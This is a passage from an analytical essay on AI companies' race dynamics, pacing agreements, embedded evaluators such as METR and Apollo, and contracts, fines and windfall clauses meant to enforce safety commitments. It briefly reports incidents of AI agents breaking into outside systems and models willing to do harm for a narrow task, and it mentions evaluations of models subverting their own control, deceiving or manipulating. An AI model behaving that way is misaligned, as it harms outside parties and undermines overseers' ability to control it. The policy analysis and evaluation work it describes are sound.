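The cutoffs also depend on safety research. If the threshold rose at speed 0.75 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, because firms would give up less progress by pacing. A hazard of 0.9, which allows both racing and pacing when the speed is 0.5, would then lie above the upper cutoff. So public spending on safety research might end a race without restricting any company, at least if the hazard stayed the same.

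### Why slowing alone fails

If the hazard is 0.9, r = 3, and both firms start level at the threshold, pacing forever is worth to each firm 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400 times its current rate of profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/2.9 = 0.345 times that rate. Both firms would be about 16 percent better off pacing.

Neither firm can reduce the danger by slowing down while its rival races. If firms A and B are level and A slows down, A loses progress, while B moves ahead and exposes both of them to the same hazard as before.

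A leader can gain some safety by slowing down, but only by giving up its lead. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it paces while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing and forces the first firm to race too, slowing down is worth 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. If the rival instead paces once it has caught up, slowing down is worth about 0.370. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

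This is an assurance game, so an agreement could settle those expectations without penalties, provided that each firm would immediately see any departure from it. The agreement would have to set the pace and state what happens to firms that start behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it has caught up, and the leader waits for it if the leader starts close enough to the threshold. That partly answers Karpf's worry that pacing would lock in the leader's position, although few leaders would want to sign such a term. It also means that a follower racing to catch up is not necessarily acting in bad faith.

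Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of renewed racing is enough to keep the firms to the agreement. Under a "grim trigger", both firms pace until either one stops, and then both race forever. The threat is credible at a hazard of 0.9, because racing is a firm's best reply to a rival that races. But it works only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing, so it cannot sustain pacing at hazards below 0.5. The model also leaves out misunderstandings. If a company could mistake a rival's routine training run for a breach, a grim trigger would turn one false alarm into a permanent race, and the companies would want a more forgiving rule.

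The statements of 12 September, when Musk, Altman and Hassabis backed Amodei's call within hours, give each firm only weak evidence that its rivals will hold back. A firm always profits more when its rival is slower, so even a firm that means to race wants its rival to believe that everyone is slowing down.

Rivals can learn more from a company's conduct, but Anthropic's is ambiguous. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed a critic's list of signs that the company was speeding up, including an in-house chip design team, deals for $500 billion in computing power and heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing, and he listed costly acts of restraint, including the delay of a model called Mythos. A competitor could conclude from this record that Anthropic will pace itself if others do,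 or that it is preparing to win.

After a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that they had slowed down reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). They slowed down within weeks of each other and without a contract, which is consistent with a pacing equilibrium but also with each company fixing its own faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to a failure of operational security and to models that were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Those problems were reason enough for Anthropic to slow down, whatever OpenAI did.

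Self-interested restraint is easier to arrange early. If both firms are already past the threshold, they must pause until it catches up, and while they wait they forgo growth and stay exposed to disaster. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms prefer waiting to racing only if the threshold will reach them within about 0.12 units of time.

### How quickly a rival must notice

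In the setup so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. But AI companies see what rivals release, and a company can use a model internally long before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between when a firm develops a new capability and when that capability reaches the market. Until then, the rival can't see the capability, and it doesn't affect profits or risk.

If a firm secretly starts to race, its first faster-built systems reach the market after a time L. The rival then notices and starts racing too, but its own faster-built systems take another L to arrive. Until then, the cheat sells systems built at the racing speed, 1, while the rival sells systems built at the restrained speed, g. This gives the cheat a permanent lead of (1 − g)L.

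According to Proposition 4, the firms can't sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, but can sustain it at every lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing holds only if the lag L is at most some limit L*, at which a firm does equally well by cheating or pacing. For this middle range, the proposition also assumes that the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff, however far the firms go. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

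With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2, r = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, L* is as follows. Values are measured from when the cheating company's faster work reaches the market, since nothing it does can change its profits before then.

1. Pacing is worth 0.4, as before.
2. While the rival's slower work is still on the market, the cheat's profit grows at a rate of 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Discounting and hazard together reduce its value at a rate of 3 + 0.9 = 3.9, so on balance it shrinks at 2.4. A stretch of length L is worth (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4.
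3. After that both firms' faster work is on the market. The cheat's profit grows at only 2 − 1 = 1, so its value shrinks at 2.9. This stretch starts from e^(−2.4L) and is worth e^(−2.4L)/2.9.
4. Added together, cheating is worth B(L) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L), or 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L).
5. This equals 0.4 when e^(−2.4L) = 0.0167/0.0718 = 0.232. So L* = 1.461/2.4, or about 0.61 units of time.

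At that lag, the company that cheats ends up 0.30 ahead. From then on, it earns about 36 percent more than it would if the two had stayed level, and its rival earns about 46 percent less.

The same calculation for other hazards shows how quickly the firms' tolerance for delay shrinks:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
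| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | any lag |

To hold back without a contract, firms that only slightly prefer pacing to racing need to learn almost instantly what their rivals are doing, while firms that greatly fear disaster can go long periods without that information.

If the lag is longer than L*, the prisoner's dilemma returns, and a binding contract can help most. At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 1, cheating is worth 0.410 and pacing 0.400, so even a modest fine for a detected breach could make pacing the better choice. The other remedy is to shorten the lag.

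### Letting outsiders in

Embedded evaluators are the main attempt to shorten it. Amodei calls them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station inside banks. Under his plan, they would report incidents and assess both the finished product and the way a company trains its models. Fudenberg and Koh argue that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They give METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most capable AI models, as an example of an evaluator that could do this.

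Until recently, outside testers often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the most severe risks may come from a company's internal use of a model, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model itself. Testers who see only the final model learn little about these risks.

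Anthropic has gone furthest. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and that the company was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. The METR team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly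 whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI followed a month later with a more limited arrangement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company with "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look at whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors, during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's project lasts six weeks and covers OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

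Altman had promised more than this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access he had announced in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, though he praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. He also noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. That is a discouraging sign for a rival wondering whether OpenAI will match its restraint, but the four-month pilot could still grow into something larger.

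Apollo and Transluce say their projects will both study whether OpenAI's models behave badly and whether OpenAI's tests would reveal it. Anthropic could read both reports and still not know how fast OpenAI was advancing.

The closest thing to a speed check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is accelerating the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, rather than only the narrow categories it had described in October.

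Anthropic's reason for the redactions is sensible, and it points to a difficulty with Fudenberg and Koh's remedy. In their model, a firm learns only its rival's capability. In practice, the evidence that a company is moving quickly includes the methods that make it quick, and publishing those methods would help everyone move faster. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing only a verdict, for example that a company has kept to an agreed pace, but rivals then have to trust the evaluator's judgment because they can't check the evidence.

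Some critics think trust would be misplaced. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would pass the legal independence test for accountants.

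Evaluators' lack of authority matters less for a self-enforcing agreement than for regulation, because they only have to inform the rivals. Rivals would learn something even if a company threw its evaluators out. Evaluators' ties to the companies matter more, because a competitor that suspects METR of going easy on Anthropic will discount a clean report, and then the lag is as long as it would be without an evaluator. Using several evaluators in each company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do, would help somewhat.

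### What METR found

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outsider can establish so far. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claimed, among other things, that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company did not know about. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

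This reassurance will stop holding as the models improve. It also came from a relatively light review that predated METR's employee-like access and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, so the criticism is good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings about a company it works with closely. That counts against part of Gyges' case. But the review doesn't show what embedded evaluators can see, because Jurkovic and colleagues were not yet embedded.

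METR had much deeper access and reviewed a different part of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November. Rivals relying on METR to tell them when Anthropic crossed that threshold would have waited nearly four months, and would then have learned only that it was plausible.

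We cannot say whether four months is too long. A unit of time in the model is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability, and nobody has measured capability on a scale that would let us convert 0.61 units into months. The answer depends on how far a company can get before its rivals find out. If AI research is accelerating, the progress a company can make unnoticed in four months will grow each year.

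### Where real companies differ from the model

Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on both companies knowing the hazard. Suppose one company estimates it at 0.3 and the other at 0.9. The first expects to earn more by racing, so it races. The second would have liked to pace, but because 0.9 is below the upper cutoff of 1, its best reply is to race as well. One optimistic company is therefore enough to start a race between the two, and they have no settled way to resolve such a disagreement. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent and considers the companies' safety claims too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove.

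Cotra thinks it is too early to discuss verification, and that outside investigators should first produce and publish much more evidence. She says that companies learn about each other's work mainly through what they publish, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Published evidence could help rivals reach similar estimates of the hazard, which an evaluator's verdict alone would not do. But the more detailed the evidence, the more of it companies will want to redact.

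The firms in the model can also see the safety threshold, but in practice no such threshold is visible. The closest substitute is one that a company writes for itself, and even METR, with access to extensive private data, could not say definitely whether Anthropic had crossed one. A grim trigger needs a clear line between keeping and breaking the agreement, and a company that sets its own threshold can change it when it wants to move faster.

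The model assumes that the threshold rises at a constant speed whatever the firms do. It therefore covers a race on speed, but not one in which companies cut their safety budgets, which would slow the threshold's rise. It also ignores the possibility that safety research needs capable models to study. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason, and that models have only now become worth taking the time to study. If he is right, g is higher today than it was then, which favours pacing.

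Two further assumptions probably make restraint look easier than it is. A firm in the model can never move faster than speed 1, so a cheating firm's lead stops growing once its rival responds. If a more capable AI also speeds up the research that produces the next one, the lead could keep growing, firms would gain more from cheating, and the tolerable lag would be shorter. The model also has only two firms. With three or more, each has to watch several rivals, and a single company that refuses to hold back can keep all of them exposed to the hazard.

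Another assumption limits how far the numbers apply to this industry. Fudenberg and Koh require r to exceed α − β, so firms must discount future profits faster than joint racing makes those profits grow. If racing doubled every company's profits each year, the model would apply only to companies that valued a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today. More patient firms might find racing more or less attractive, since they would give more weight both to the growth and to the disaster that could end it.

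## What a binding contract changes

Where rivals would gain by cheating on an informal understanding, a contract can still hold them back if it makes cheating expensive enough.

### How large the fine must be

Suppose that both firms in the two-firm game have signed a contract to keep up their safety effort. A firm that cuts owes a fine F if somebody discovers the breach and proves it, which happens with probability p. Cutting therefore costs an average of pF, and firm A's payoffs are now:

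| | B keeps safety effort | B cuts safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safety effort** | 6 | 2 |
| **A cuts safety effort** | 9 − pF | 4 − pF |

If B keeps, A loses by cutting when pF exceeds 3. If B cuts, A loses by cutting when pF exceeds 2. So when pF is above 3, keeping is A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore keep without having to trust each other, and no one pays the fine.

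If half of all breaches are detected, the fine F must exceed 6 to deter cutting. If a firm can pay at most 5, the chance of detection p must exceed 0.6. With a fine of 5 and p = 0.5, a firm that cuts pays 2.5 on average. It then does better by cutting if its rival keeps (6.5 against 6), but by keeping if its rival cuts (2 against 1.5). The fine therefore stops both firms from cutting together, but one can still cut while the other keeps.

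Gan's model gives a rough idea of how large such a fine might be in dollars. Suppose three evenly matched companies follow the common rule that is best for them as a group, and one secretly finishes a month early. It gains 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the reward comes sooner, and 2.5 percent because its odds of winning improve. Its share of the added hazard takes away less than 0.1 percent, leaving a net gain of about 2.7 percent. With a year's head start, its chance of winning rises from 33 to 55 percent and its expected payoff by about a third.

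Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, put Anthropic's valuation in April at $800 billion. If that were Anthropic's expected payoff, the average cost of cheating would have to exceed about $21 billion for a one-month head start and about $270 billion for a year. If half of all breaches went undiscovered, the fines would have to be twice as large. These amounts depend on Gan's invented example, but a fixed fine would probably be a mistake, because the fine would have to grow with the head start. For a long head start, it could approach everything the company owns.

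### What a court will enforce

When a party breaks a contract, courts normally make it compensate the other party's loss. If A cuts alone, B falls from 6 to 2 and loses 4, while A gains only 3. Full compensation would deter A only if p were above 0.75. At p = 0.5, A would pay an average of 2 and would still cut. To deter A, the contract would then need a fine of more than 6, over one and a half times B's loss.

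Common-law courts, such as those of the United States and England, may refuse to enforce a clause like that. They accept a sum agreed in advance if it is a fair estimate of the loss, but not if it is there to punish. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, the sum must be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. That difficulty helps AI companies, since hardly anyone could prove how much a rival lost by falling a month behind. But the weaker the monitoring, the further a fine must exceed the loss to make up for breaches that nobody discovers, and the more it looks like a penalty.

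English law has become more flexible. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that an agreed sum payable on breach may exceed the loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract performed. An AI company could argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing a rival's accident from killing its own people. French law allows contractual penalties but lets judges reduce excessive ones. The companies might therefore consider these differences when choosing which law governs the contract.

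The public's losses count for little in any of these systems. If a cut exposes everyone else to harm worth 50, B can still claim only its own loss of 4. The public normally cannot sue over a contract between two companies, and it cannot stop them from cancelling the contract if both come to prefer racing.

A court also cannot collect more than a company owns. This matters most after a disaster, when the company responsible may have nothing left and its victims may not be alive to claim damages.

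### Deposits, injunctions and arbitration

An agreement can make sure that a company is able to pay by requiring it to deposit money with a bank or another third party, which gives the money to the other signatories after a proven breach. The company then cannot spend the money before anyone makes a claim. But a firm with 5 cannot deposit 7 unless a parent company or an insurer backs it, and a court may also treat the loss of an excessive deposit as a penalty. Deposits also tie up money that companies would otherwise spend on computing power, and Google could afford this more easily than a start-up.

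An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Suppose a court stops A's cut whenever it comes to light, before A has gained anything, so that A ends up with 6. At p = 0.5, A gets 9 half the time and 6 half the time, an average of 7.5. A still does better by cutting, because it loses nothing if caught. But a fine of just over 3 would now deter it, rather than just over 6. That is less than the 4 that B stood to lose, so a court would be less likely to see it as a penalty. The contract would have to name the sum, because a rival protected in time has no loss to claim. Even then, an American court might refuse to enforce the agreed sum if there was clearly no loss.

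A court would rarely act in time to undo everything a company gained by breaking the contract. A company ordered to stop a training run keeps what it has already learned from it. Courts are also more willing to forbid an act than to supervise a continuing duty. A judge could order a company not to start a training run before a certain date, but would find it much harder to make the company do good safety research. For enforcement, at least, this is a reason to prefer speed limits to spending minimums in a contract. A company that defies an injunction can be punished for contempt of court, and the rule against contractual penalties does not apply to that punishment.

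The companies could also agree to let private arbitrators settle disputes. They could choose arbitrators who understand AI development and show them training records that the companies would never publish. This could raise p by making breaches easier to prove. Arbitration does less to raise F, because arbitrators need the courts to seize a company's money. Most countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, but courts can refuse on some grounds, including that an award violates public policy.

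None of this helps if competition law makes the contract void, or if its wording leaves open what counts as a breach.

### Voluntary commitments and blanket punishment

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, argue that this can be an advantage. In their model, two companies race for a prize of 10,000 that takes about 100 steps of safe development to reach. Working safely costs a company 1 per round, while working unsafely costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. The two companies also share an income of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds. If a company that always works unsafely wins or ties, it loses everything with a probability called the risk. Companies tend to copy strategies that earn more, and the researchers calculate which strategies prevail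 in a population of 100.

Without commitments or punishment, the outcome depends on the risk:

- Below 33 percent, two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones. They finish 1.5 times as fast, so they do better as long as 1.5 × (1 − risk) is greater than 1. Unsafe work also prevails.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, both companies would earn more if both worked safely, but unsafe work still prevails. This is the dilemma that a contract would have to solve.
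- Above 78 percent, safe work prevails without any help.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, an earlier paper by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), modeled safe companies that punished every unsafe rival by slowing it down, which also slowed the punisher. This reduced unsafe work in the middle range, even when the punisher slowed itself down as much as its rival. But when punishment slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also reduced unsafe work at low risk, where both companies would have earned more by taking chances. Rewarding safe rivals by helping them go faster avoided this problem, but usually reduced unsafe work less in the middle range.

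In the 2021 model, a company can offer before the race to commit to safe work. The commitment holds only if both companies make it, and a company faces punishment only for breaking it. There are five strategies:

- Commit, work safely and punish a partner that cheats.
- Commit and work safely, but never punish.
- Commit and then work unsafely.
- Refuse to commit and work unsafely.
- Refuse to commit but work safely anyway.

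Companies that use either of the first two strategies work unsafely if their rival refuses to commit, so the rival gains no head start on them by refusing.

Punishment in the main runs lowered a cheat's speed by 1 and the punisher's by either 0.3 or 1. Companies that openly refused to commit prevailed at low risk, those that committed and punished cheats prevailed in the lower part of the middle range, and those that worked safely without a commitment prevailed at higher risk. Compared with blanket punishment, voluntary commitments left low-risk development alone when punishers lost 0.3 of their speed, and reduced unsafe work in much of the middle range when they lost 1. The scheme worked less well in the second case, because some companies then committed, cheated and survived. Han and colleagues conclude that signatories need an effective way to punish cheats, and suggest damaging their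 public reputation. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, though a milder punishment did less to reduce unsafe work in the middle range.

The argument for leaving alone companies that refuse to sign depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the company that took the risk. If a disaster could harm everyone, a 30 percent risk would be unacceptable to the public even if both companies profited from taking it, and the freedom not to sign would be a serious weakness.

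The model also idealizes enforcement. It assumes that a punisher always detects a breach by the next round and that the punishment slows the cheat down. An injunction might do that, but a fine would not do it directly. Han and colleagues say that their scheme needs less new legal machinery than some alternatives because ordinary contracts can ensure compliance. That claim seems too optimistic given the limits on damages and penalties.

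### Giving away the prize

Fines work only if somebody discovers the breach. A contract could instead reduce what a company gains by getting ahead, and it is much easier to see who is ahead than who has cut safety. Suppose the firms in the two-firm game agree to split all their earnings equally. A firm that cuts alone then gets half of 9 + 2, or 5.5, which is less than the 6 it gets if both keep. If its rival cuts, it gets 5.5 by keeping and 4 by cutting too. So each firm does best to keep, and nobody needs to inspect anyone's safety work. Equal sharing works here because a lone cut lowers the firms' total from 12 to 11. If cutting alone paid 11 instead of 9, the total would rise to 13, and equal sharing would not stop a firm from cutting.

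In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a related idea, the windfall clause, originally to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. Companies promise to donate a substantial part of their profits to good causes if AI ever makes those profits extremely large. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e. The winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize. Every team values a fully donated prize at 1 − d, so at d = 0 it values the donation as much as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it considers the donation as bad as a disaster.

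1. The winner gets (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d).
2. A loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d).
3. The difference is (1 − τ)e. Without the clause it was e.

If the winner gives away everything, teams no longer care who wins, so none has a reason to skimp on safety. Each then gets 1 − d with no risk of disaster.

Firms have more to gain from the clause, and so more reason to sign, when the race is more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2, a race in which both teams know each other's capability has a 23 percent risk of disaster and an expected value of 0.58 to each team. Giving away the whole prize is better if d is below 0.42. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, the risk rises to 67 percent and the expected value falls to 0.17, so both teams would sign even if d were as high as 0.83.

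In the analysis, firms usually would not want to leave the contract after learning who was ahead, because a leader with a narrow lead still needs its rivals to stop racing. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe anyway would want to leave, since the clause would only cost it money.

That comparison, between having a clause and having none, leaves out a company that keeps the clause during the race but refuses to pay after winning, when paying no longer makes it any safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes O'Keefe and colleagues' concern that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. A windfall payment comes due when one company may be the richest in the world, whereas a fine for cutting safety would come due while the companies were still rivals of similar size.

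Real companies would also struggle to raise money if they had promised to give away the whole prize. This problem does not arise in the model, because the teams' capabilities are fixed and so they need no investors. OpenAI tried a weaker version on its own. *Planning for AGI and beyond* described a cap on shareholders' returns, meant to keep the company from trying "to capture value without bound". OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares when it restructured in 2025. Even while the cap applied, it did not reduce what a rival could win.

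### Splitting the prize between rivals

The companies could also contract to share part of the prize. Gan does not discuss such a contract, but the model shows what it would do. In the main example, each of the three companies keeps B regardless, and the prize is 3B. The prize is therefore half of the 6B total, so π is 0.5.

Suppose that the companies agree to split half the prize equally, whoever wins. Each is then sure of B + 1.5B/3 = 1.5B, as long as no catastrophe happens. Only 1.5B of the same 6B total is left to compete for, so π falls to 0.25. The hurdle for a month of delay, Nr + κ(N−1)π, falls from 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent, to 0.75 + 3.75, or 4.5 percent.

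That is a little over half the old hurdle, but research falls by much more than half. The reason is that V, the hazard that a month of delay removes, rises quickly with research at first and then flattens out:

| Share of computing power spent on research | Hazard removed by a month of delay |
|---|---|
| 0.06% | 0.25% |
| 0.33% | 0.75% |
| 3.1% | 2.75% |
| 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 8.3% |

Companies slow down until V has fallen to the hurdle, so they stop at 8.4 percent instead of 50. The takeoff period lasts 29 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. The best common rule with a 12-month limit on delay does only slightly better, at 47 percent.

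Sharing works better than donating the same amount, because companies that share have more to lose in a catastrophe, whoever wins. If the winner instead gave half the prize to causes the companies did not value at all, each company would still be sure of only B, and the contested 1.5B would be a third of the remaining 4.5B. The hurdle would be about 5.8 percent instead of 4.5 percent.

In this example, three evenly matched companies would have good reason to sign. Their chance of surviving to collect anything would rise from 25 to 51 percent, and their total reward would stay the same. A company confident of winning would give up more by signing, and it might also estimate the risk at much less than 75 percent. The contract would also have to define the prize, which would be difficult for Google because its AI earns money inside search, advertising and cloud services. Political or military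 influence, which may be part of what companies are racing for, cannot be divided the way money can.

### Publishing every finding

Another way to prevent a head start is to share the research. Gan considers companies that all publish their capability findings immediately. They all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so competition for the prize disappears. The other cause of racing disappears too. When one of N companies does a little more research, the shared frontier moves 1/N as far as it would if all of them did. This brings the company's own reward closer and raises the hazard in the same proportion, so the 1/N cancels out. The company then accepts another month of delay whenever V ≥ r, just as it should under a common rule, and average research falls to the same 0.06 percent.

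Gan adds three caveats. A company that publishes late has a head start until then. A company that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. The model also leaves out the fact that foreign rivals can read whatever a company publishes. The first two would be hard to police by contract, because an outsider would have to detect a discovery that the company had not announced.

Gan measures the companies' shared effort by their average research, so three companies that pool their findings advance no faster than one would alone if it devoted the same share of its computing power to research. If the companies could build on each other's discoveries, the frontier would move faster for the same effort.

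Sharing findings would also make companies more equal, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model the closest rivals skimp most on safety. If a company could still get ahead by testing its product less before release, companies might compete harder by cutting tests. Gan's model holds safety spending fixed, so its result does not cover this case. A contract to pool findings would probably need a separate minimum for safety effort.

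### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

Removing a competitor could reduce the risk considerably. In Gan's example, the risk is 75 percent with three companies racing and 53 percent with two, not counting any help the third gives the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such help would also widen the leader's advantage and let it be more careful.

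Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers it likely that OpenAI added the clause to prevent a race rather than to secure its own success. It also argues that developers would find it harder to back out of an agreement to build one joint system than one to build compatible systems. But merging two teams would be expensive to organise, and the article found no real case of developers merging to solve a coordination problem. Developers facing such problems usually settled for common standards.

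OpenAI's charter promises that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and will help it instead. This promise is not a contract, because OpenAI made it to the world at large, received nothing in return, and would decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to success. To make it binding, OpenAI would have to sign an agreement with a named rival and let an outsider judge when the condition was met. They would have to sign before either knew who would be ahead, because once one company is clearly ahead, the one behind has much more to give up by signing.

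OpenAI's later statements put less weight on stepping aside. Desmarais reported that the new principles the company published in April 2026 do not mention it, although the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause intact. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Under that plan, OpenAI would stay in the race, and its rivals would have to accept the same limits.

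## How imprecise terms let a signatory escape

Fines, deposits and injunctions work only against conduct that a contract forbids. A company that wants to speed up without paying can look for harmful conduct that the wording allows. Its options depend on how much the parties foresaw when they signed and how much they can prove later.

### Why contracts have gaps

An incomplete contract does not settle what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Almost all real contracts are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) lists the reasons economists usually give. The parties cannot foresee everything, and what they do foresee may cost too much to write down. A court also has to understand the terms and check the facts before it can enforce the contract.

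Checking the facts is hard because a company may know something it cannot prove. Contract theorists call a fact observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also establish it in court. Suppose A's engineers learn from former colleagues that B has halved its testing. A knows about the breach, but B holds the records that would prove it. The economists Hart and Moore assumed in a 1988 model that a court cannot find out who was at fault when a trade falls through. A judge could face the same problem if two AI companies promised to run joint safety tests and the tests never took place.

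In the theory that Grossman and Hart developed in the 1980s, the owner of an asset may use it in any way that no contract, custom or law rules out. Economists call this right residual control. AI companies control their own models, data and computing power, so a gap in an agreement between them favours whichever company wants to go faster.

Economists disagree about whether unforeseen events have to leave gaps in a contract. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that parties need not describe future events if they can attach probabilities to their future payoffs. Tirole gives the example of a research firm that hopes to discover something worth V to a buyer, though neither yet knows what it will be. They agree that the firm will later name a technique, which the buyer can take at a fixed price below V or refuse. The buyer will take the technique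 only if it is useful, so no court has to judge the invention.

Maskin and Tirole's solution fails if the parties can renegotiate. If the price is above half of V, the buyer can refuse a useful technique, pretend it is worthless, and then bargain the price down to half of V. Hart and Moore defended the theory of incomplete contracts against such criticism in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999). The solution would probably not help AI companies much in any case, because they can renegotiate whenever they like and disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

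An agreement can fail to prevent harmful conduct in several ways. It may have a gap, such as limiting training but not what a company does with a model afterwards. It may use a vague word, such as "adequate" testing, which leaves open whether two days of tests would be a breach. Or it may set a precise limit that doesn't achieve its purpose, such as a cap on the computing power used in training, which a company can obey while making its AI more dangerous by other means. Only the vague word is an imprecise term. Replacing it with a number makes clear what counts as a breach, but the number may not achieve its purpose either.

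### Effort goes where the measure is

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why precise measures go wrong. Its best-known example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In the main version of the model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. Higher pay for one task then draws attention away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any task that competes with it. A fixed wage can be best even when part of the work can be measured well.

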